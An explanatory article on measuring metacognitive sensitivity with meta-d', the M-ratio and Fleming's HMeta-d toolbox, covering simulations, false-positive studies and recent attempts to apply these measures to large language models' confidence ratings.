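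The Normal(0, 1) prior on μ centres the group's typical ratio on 1, with a 95% range from 0.14 to 7.1. Fleming checked the prior against 167 individual estimates from his laboratory's earlier perception experiments, and made it somewhat wider than their distribution. With data as noisy as the first case above, the prior would move the group estimate only about 2% of the way towards 1 in a group of 20 people, and about 6% in a group of seven.

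The multiplier ξ is mathematically redundant. Fleming added it because the software's estimate of the group's spread sometimes got stuck near zero. If the estimated spread is tiny, every subject's ratio has to sit close to the group's, and a tiny spread then fits those ratios well. With ξ in the model, the software can widen or narrow the whole group in one step. Statisticians call this parameter expansion.

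HMeta-d also handles response bias differently from Maniscalco and Lau's method. *Parameterization of the meta-d' model*, a guide on CRAN, the public archive of R packages, explains that HMeta-d sets meta-c equal to c, whereas Maniscalco and Lau keep the ratio c/d' constant. For a subject with d' = 2, c = 0.5 and an M-ratio of 0.5, meta-c would be 0.5 under HMeta-d's rule and 0.25 under theirs. The two rules agree when c is zero, but for a strongly biased subject the two programs fit slightly different models.

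### Running it

Each subject's input is two lists of counts, one per stimulus. For the tutorial subject, these are the two rows of the original table. The user collects all subjects' lists and passes them to a single function.

The toolbox then calls JAGS, a free program that randomly samples parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. A histogram of the samples approximates the posterior. The toolbox runs several sequences of samples, called chains, and discards the early part of each so that the starting point doesn't affect the result.

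The user has to check that the chains agree. The R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and Fleming takes a value below 1.1 as a sign of convergence. In his simulation of 20 subjects with 400 trials each and a true ratio of 0.8, R-hat was 1.000 and the posterior centred on 0.8.

To compare two groups in the original toolbox, the user fits each group separately, subtracts one set of posterior samples from the other, and checks whether the 95% interval of the difference includes zero.

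Fleming warns against putting the individual M-ratios from the joint fit into a t-test, because a t-test assumes that the values are independent, and here each one depends on everyone else's data. The error can be large. Suppose 20 people's M-ratios have a true spread of 0.3 in log units, and each is measured with a standard error of 0.6. The hierarchical fit pulls the estimates so close together that a t-test would give a standard error of about 0.03 for the group mean, when the correct value is 0.15.

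### Fleming's simulations

Fleming compared HMeta-d with separate fits on simulated groups of 20 subjects, who each completed 20, 50, 100, 200 or 400 trials and used two confidence levels. He varied d' and the confidence criteria, set the true M-ratio to 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and repeated each setting 100 times. He counted a false positive for the separate fits when the group's mean ratio differed significantly from the true one in a t-test, and for HMeta-d when the 95% credible interval excluded the true ratio.

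With moderate values of d' and the criteria, all the methods did about equally well. With fewer than about 100 trials per subject, the separate fits were inaccurate when d' was low or the criteria were extreme. They severely underestimated the ratio at low d', which could make ideal observers appear to have poor metacognition, and overestimated it at high d'. Across all the settings, separate fits gave too many false positives below about 200 trials per subject, while HMeta-d did so only below about 50.

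When the true ratio was 1, HMeta-d could have looked accurate just because its prior also centres on 1. Fleming therefore included ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, and HMeta-d recovered those too, except that every method overestimated the ratio for subjects with a high d' and only about 20 trials. A subject with d' = 2 makes about three errors in 20 trials, which is too few for any method to estimate confidence in errors well.

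The simulations tested HMeta-d under favourable conditions. The data came from the same model that HMeta-d fits, response bias was zero, and all the subjects in a group had the same true ratio, which is the ideal case for pooling. The simulations show that HMeta-d uses scarce data well if the meta-d' model is right, but not how well it works for people whose confidence doesn't follow that model.

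### Brain lesions and links between domains

Fleming also reanalysed data from an earlier study of patients who had undergone brain surgery. He compared seven patients with lesions in the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, with 19 healthy controls. On each trial, participants saw two patches of dots, chose the one with more dots, and rated their confidence on a sliding scale. Fleming grouped these ratings into four levels.

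The patients had a lower M-ratio than the controls, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The controls' posterior overlapped with 1. The patients' posterior was wider, as expected with only seven patients.

The original study had found the same deficit using separate fits, so the reanalysis shows that the result holds under both methods, but does not show that it would appear in new patients. More strikingly, the original study also found that the same patients had normal metacognition on a memory task, which Fleming left out of the reanalysis to keep the example simple.

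Earlier studies disagreed about whether people with good insight into their perception also have good insight into their memory. Measurement noise may be part of the reason. If each task measures the M-ratio with a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.6 between the two tasks will appear as about 0.36, which a small study could easily miss.

HMeta-d can estimate the correlation inside the model. It assumes that each subject's two log ratios come from a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and it gives ρ a uniform prior from −1 to 1. The posterior for ρ then accounts for the uncertainty in each ratio. Fleming demonstrated this on one simulated data set of 100 subjects with a true correlation of 0.6. The 95% interval contained the true value, but a single data set can't establish how often it would.

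### False positives in real data

Rausch and Zehetleitner (2023), in *Evaluating false positive rates of standard and hierarchical measures of metacognitive accuracy*, built 5,000 artificial experiments from 46 data sets in the Confidence Database, so they did not have to rely on any model of confidence. For each experiment, they picked a data set at random, drew two groups of participants from it with replacement, and then resampled each participant's trials, also with replacement. Both groups came from the same pool, so any significant difference between them was a false positive. They also gave each participant a random number and tested whether it predicted the M-ratio. A sound method should find an effect in about 5% of cases.

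| Analysis | False-positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups: HMeta-d, separate priors for each group | 6.68% | 5.94–7.42% |
| Two groups: HMeta-d, prior on the difference | 4.54% | 3.96–5.16% |
| Two groups: separate fits, t-test on M-ratio | 4.14% | 3.62–4.72% |
| Two groups: separate fits, t-test on log M-ratio | 5.32% | 4.72–5.96% |
| Continuous predictor: HMeta-d, default priors | 3.83% | 3.29–4.44% |
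| Continuous predictor: HMeta-d, weak priors | 4.31% | 3.73–4.94% |
| Continuous predictor: HMeta-d, strong priors | 1.85% | 1.51–2.29% |

The standard way of comparing groups in HMeta-d gives about a third more false positives than it should. Rausch and Zehetleitner suggest that separate priors pull each person's estimate towards their own group's average and so exaggerate the difference between groups. Fitting both groups in one model, with a prior on the difference, fixed the problem. But that model differs in other ways too, such as assuming the same spread of ratios in both groups, so the simulations don't establish that separate priors were the cause.

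The low false-positive rates for continuous predictors are also a problem, because an analysis that produces too few false positives will miss more real effects. Weak priors bring the rate closer to 5%, but Rausch and Zehetleitner don't recommend them because such priors give too much probability to implausibly large M-ratios. They would rather researchers kept sensible priors and recruited enough participants.

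These results can be reconciled with Fleming's, even though the separate fits look fine here and HMeta-d looks slightly worse. Fleming tested one group's ratio against a known true value, using data generated by the model, while Rausch and Zehetleitner compared two groups, using real data. If separate fits underestimate everyone's ratio by 20%, a test of whether the group's ratio equals 1 will be biased, but a comparison of two similar groups won't be, because the errors cancel. Fleming's 100 repetitions per setting were also too few to tell a rate of 5% from one of 7%.

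Neither study covers groups that differ in d' or in how they use the confidence scale, which is a common and difficult case. The errors in separate fits would then no longer cancel. HMeta-d should help when trials are scarce, but it can't remove the M-ratio's remaining dependence on performance.

Fleming used separate priors for the lesion patients, so that result is somewhat more likely to be a false positive. It's hard to say how much more likely, because Rausch and Zehetleitner only used data sets with at least 20 participants.

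### Later versions

Comparing two groups is a special case of regression, with group membership as the predictor. Harrison, Garfinkel and colleagues (2021) used a regression version of HMeta-d in *The Filter Detection Task for measurement of breathing-related interoception and metacognition*, a study of how well people notice changes in their own breathing. Trials in such experiments are slow, so each person completes few of them. The regression estimates the link between the M-ratio and a trait such as anxiety inside the model, which avoids the mistake of taking individual estimates out of the model and analysing them in a separate test.

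Kevin O'Neill and Fleming have written a successor to the toolbox. *Package 'hmetad'* (O'Neill and Fleming, 2026) describes an R package that accepts ordinary regression formulas, so users no longer have to write new model code for each experimental design. It runs on Stan, a more efficient alternative to JAGS. Users can switch to Maniscalco and Lau's rule for response bias, allow negative M-ratios, or model individual trials, for instance to test whether metacognition is worse when attention lapses. The first version appeared in March 2026, and CRAN's *History of the hmetad package* recommends the package over the older toolbox. The same page lists a Python version of Maniscalco and Lau's single-subject code, but only MATLAB and R interfaces for HMeta-d.

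Rausch and Zehetleitner tested the JAGS code, so the exact rates they found may not apply to hmetad. They advise putting a prior on the difference between groups, which hmetad's regression formulas make easy.

### Choosing a method

HMeta-d is the best choice for questions about a group when each person has about 50 to 200 trials. Its advantage shrinks with more trials, and to compare two groups with similar performance, a reasonable alternative is to fit each person separately and run a t-test on the log ratios.

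For scoring individuals, Fleming considers a single-subject maximum-likelihood fit simpler and faster. A Bayesian fit of one person, however, also shows how uncertain the score is. In a worked example from metacoglab, the group that maintains hmetad, a simulated subject has a d' of 0.75 and a true M-ratio of 0.37. After 1,000 trials, the estimated M-ratio is 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.87. Pooling data across people can make an estimate like this more stable, but it pulls the person's score toward the rest of the group, which is unhelpful for finding out how that person differs from them.

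AUROC2 suits tasks with more than two possible answers, which the meta-d' model can't handle. It is also enough when researchers only want to know whether a subject has any metacognition, as in studies of infants or of people performing near chance. But AUROC2 depends on task performance, the problem that led to the M-ratio, so differences in skill can distort comparisons between groups.

Researchers should choose which measure to report before they see the results. Rausch and Zehetleitner calculated that trying two measures and reporting whichever one gives a significant effect raises the false-positive rate to about 8%. With nine measures, the rate reaches 16.6% for group comparisons and 17.9% for continuous predictors.

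## Can these measures be applied to AI systems?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can give a confidence rating with each answer, so researchers can analyse its ratings much as they would a person's. They usually test AI confidence with a measure of calibration called the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

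Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, which is perfect, but its AUROC2 is 0.5 and its meta-d' is zero because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares this model with one that is right 80% of the time and gives 95% confidence for its correct answers and 60% for its errors. The second model's ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, which is worse than the first model's even though its ratings separate every error from the correct answers. The same thing happened earlier with the Brier score.

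Meta-d' and the M-ratio can't replace a calibration test because they don't measure whether the stated percentages are accurate. A user who only has time to check the ten least confident answers needs sensitivity, but deciding whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable requires calibration.

In *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), Fleming proposed using these methods to map introspection in artificial systems as well as in people and animals, since they can separate introspective ability from response bias and task skill. In the seven preregistered experiments of *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, he and Clara Colombatto found that people thought an AI was more confident than a human who behaved identically. Colombatto and Fleming traced this to people's prior beliefs about what each could do. So an AI could mislead its users even if its confidence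 were informative about its accuracy.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys several early attempts by other researchers to measure metacognition in language models. Wang and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones and calculated a ratio very similar to the M-ratio, under a different name. Trinh and colleagues used meta-d' to help choose which of several models should answer a question. Park and colleagues asked models for an answer and, separately, whether they knew the answer.

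### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks that fit the signal detection model, because each has two possible stimuli and two possible answers:

- Sentiment: is this sentence positive or negative?
- Source: did this sentence come from speech or from writing?
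- Missing word: has someone deleted a "the" from this sentence?

Servajean and Servajean presented each sentence to the model in a new conversation, and the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 together. Each estimate used 10,000 sentences, or 20,000 for the sentiment task, where d' was above 3 and errors were rare. They fitted each combination of model and task separately with Fleming's HMeta-d toolbox. They had enough trials that they didn't need to pool data across subjects.

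| Task | Model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Source | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Source | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Source | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
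| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The M-ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, all reliably below the ideal of 1. A ratio of 0.8 is typical in human experiments, but no people did these tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether the models' metacognition is better or worse than a person's.

The table also shows why correcting for d' matters. GPT-5's M-ratio barely changed between tasks, but its AUROC2 was 0.87 on one and 0.73 on another. Across all nine combinations, the rank correlation between AUROC2 and d' was 0.9. DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the source task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

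Servajean and Servajean picked that pair to illustrate the problem, and the comparison is unusual because both the model and the task differ. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC2 and the M-ratio mostly agreed. Differences in d' are also only part of the explanation. On the source and missing-word tasks, the models used only part of the five-point scale, and coarse ratings lower AUROC2. On a fine scale, an ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d' of 1.77 would have an AUROC2 of about 0.77, and one with DeepSeek's 2.25 would have about 0.83. The reversal would remain, but the gap would shrink from 0.14 to about 0.06.

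DeepSeek's M-ratio was clearly lower than GPT-5's on the sentiment and source tasks. However, GPT-5 ran with its default "medium" level of reasoning, and DeepSeek ran with its thinking mode off, so the difference may come from the settings. It isn't obvious whether reasoning would raise or lower M-ratio. Liu and colleagues cite work by Sha and colleagues in which long chains of reasoning improved models' answers but made their self-assessment worse.

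Mistral's M-ratio was 0.90 on the sentiment task but 0.77 and 0.69 on the others, so a ratio from one task may not be a good guide to a model in general. Mistral had its highest ratio on its easiest task, so these differences aren't explained by the M-ratio's tendency to fall on easier tasks, which Rahnev measured in people. The narrow error margins cover only the choice of sentences, and a different prompt or setting could shift the scores by more than these margins.

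In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. On the sentiment task, GPT-5's type 1 criterion moved from 0.25 to −0.63 when one answer was risky and to 0.93 when the other was, so it gave the risky answer less often in both cases. DeepSeek's criterion moved less, from 0.21 to 0.14 and 0.31. Most of the other shifts were also in the cautious direction. The experiment shows that instructions can change a model's response bias, but it doesn't test metacognitive sensitivity, because the models gave no confidence ratings.

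All three models came out in August or September 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable meta-d' fit for a later flagship model.

### Why open-ended questions break the method

People mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions, such as "Who painted this?" or "What is the capital of Mongolia?" These questions don't involve two stimuli, S1 and S2, or a choice between two answers. A researcher can label each answer right or wrong and record the chatbot's confidence, but can't calculate an ordinary d' from that data.

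One workaround is to treat correct answers as "S2 trials", errors as "S1 trials", and confidence in the upper half of the scale as the response "S2". The resulting d' measures how well high and low confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d' measures the same separation using the finer levels of the same scale. Unlike in a real two-choice task, both are computed from one table of confidence by correctness.

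If confidence is normally distributed for both correct answers and errors, with equal spread, d' and meta-d' will both estimate the distance between the two means, and their ratio will be about 1. The ratio will be about 1 whether the means are 2 standard deviations apart, which would make confidence very informative, or 0.2, which would make it nearly useless. It departs from 1 mainly when the spreads are unequal.

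Cacioli originally used the M-ratio in this way, then dropped it in a later version of the paper. In Cacioli's data, ranking the models by M-ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by the ratio of the two spreads (rank correlation 0.95). Before the later version appeared, other work had built on the original analysis. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites the differences that analysis found between areas of knowledge, alongside a plan to find a model's weakest area and train it only there, but M-ratios from open-ended questions are a poor guide to which area is weakest.

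### Measuring information instead

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, which needs only the table of confidence by correctness. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a subject is right with probability p, the entropy of correctness is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty H is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the subject is always right. Knowing the confidence rating usually reduces this uncertainty. The average reduction is the information that confidence carries about correctness, and dividing it by H gives the score. A score of 0 means the ratings give no information about correctness, and a score of 1 means they show exactly which answers are right.

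The subject in Fleming's tutorial data got 298 of 332 answers right, so H, the entropy of whether an answer is correct, is 0.4766 bits. The entropy is 0.145 bits among answers rated 3, 0.571 among those rated 2, and 0.943 among those rated 1. The average of these, weighted by the number of answers at each rating, is 0.3795 bits. The ratings therefore carry 0.4766 − 0.3795 = 0.0971 bits of information about correctness, and the score is 0.0971/0.4766, or 0.20.

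Although this score is low, the subject's metacognition was close to ideal for their d'. An ideal observer with the same d' who spread their ratings over the correct answers in the same way would score only about 0.22. Dividing by H adjusts for how often the subject is right, but not for how much evidence they had for telling right answers from wrong ones. Dayan shows that even an ideal observer's score falls as d' falls. With a continuous confidence scale, the ideal score is about 0.19 when d' is 2 and 0.06 when d' is 1. So although Cacioli calls the score a measure of efficiency, it doesn't correct for performance as the M-ratio is meant to.

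Dayan has another version that does. It divides the information in the ratings by the amount an ideal observer with the same d' would provide. But it needs a d', so it can't be used for open-ended questions either. Both versions also tend to rise with the number of confidence levels, so scores from different rating scales aren't directly comparable.

### Cacioli's corrected results

Cacioli asked four small open models 8,000 factual questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions collections. Each model answered every question at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer and sorted these averages into eight levels.

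The July 2026 version of the paper also corrected a mistake in the scoring. The original program often marked an answer wrong if the right name appeared inside a longer sentence. Checked against 1,200 human judgements, it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. This had produced a striking headline result, in which the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. The corrected figures, at a temperature of 1, are:

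| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information score, TriviaQA | AUROC2, TriviaQA | Information score, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 | 0.108 |

Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, and its rank on the information score fell from first to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and information is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, the TriviaQA correlation means little. Cacioli no longer claims that accuracy and information are linked. The text still describes Gemma as the least informative model on both sets of questions, but in the corrected table Mistral scores lower than Gemma on Natural Questions.

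Some findings did survive, including that all four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. The scores also relate to a practical use of confidence, discarding the answers a model is least sure of. Keeping only the most confident half raised accuracy by 26 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Base and by 17 for Gemma, though part of that difference arose because Gemma started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve.

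Even with the new scoring, 18% of the answers marked wrong in a further check were right, and this rate varied between models. The simpler AUROC2 ranks the four models in the same order as the information score on both sets of questions.

### Where the confidence comes from

Servajean and Servajean asked models to state their confidence, while Cacioli calculated confidence from token probabilities. The two measures can differ. Token probabilities are finely graded, but they also reflect how predictable the wording is. A model may know the answer and still give each word a modest probability because there are several good ways to phrase it. Some companies don't provide token probabilities, so stated ratings are the only option for their models.

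Models' stated confidence ratings are coarse. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For each model, the three numbers it used most made up at least 78% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. The models still used round numbers disproportionately on unusual scales. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model gave ratings clearly outside the range 21% of the time.

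This clustering makes the ECE less stable. For GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test, the same answers and ratings gave an ECE of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins that held equal numbers of answers.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20 because it gave the highest "meta-d'" and M-ratio for every model they tested. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their formula for meta-d' is actually the formula for type 2 d', which changes with how often a subject reports high confidence. They count a rating as high if it is above 90% of the scale or, in a second analysis, 95%. If a model usually gives 95 on a 100-point scale but 18 on a 20-point scale, the 90% cut-off would count its usual rating as high on the first and low on the second, even if its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones equally well on both. Calibration also improved with the shorter scale,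 but it is a different property from how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

Dai and Wang also derive d' from the confidence ratings, so their M-ratios have the same problem as Cacioli's original ones. They report 0.92 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 0–100 scale. These models are newer than the ones Servajean and Servajean tested, but the M-ratios from the two studies are not comparable.

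### Metacognition scores and awareness

A model's score, high or low, doesn't establish whether the model is aware of what it knows. Fleming and Lau gave a similar warning about people. Some researchers had taken low metacognitive sensitivity as evidence that a person had no conscious experience of a stimulus. But suppose someone vividly hallucinates a target and reports it with high confidence. The experimenter records a confident error, which lowers the person's metacognitive sensitivity, even though the person had a conscious experience and their confidence was reasonable given what they saw.

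Sensitivity can also be above chance without awareness. People with blindsight, usually caused by damage to the brain's visual cortex, can respond correctly to things they say they can't see. Some get a "hunch" that something appeared but don't report any visual experience of it. If they are more confident when they have a hunch, and the hunches are often right, their confidence will track their accuracy.

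The 2026 studies of AI make no claim about awareness. Servajean and Servajean leave open whether the models monitor themselves or only mimic how people express confidence, and say that managing risk depends on whether the ratings predict errors. Cacioli likewise says that a high score doesn't mean a model "knows that it knows" in any deep sense. The models in that study didn't report their confidence, so Cacioli calculated it from the probabilities of their words.
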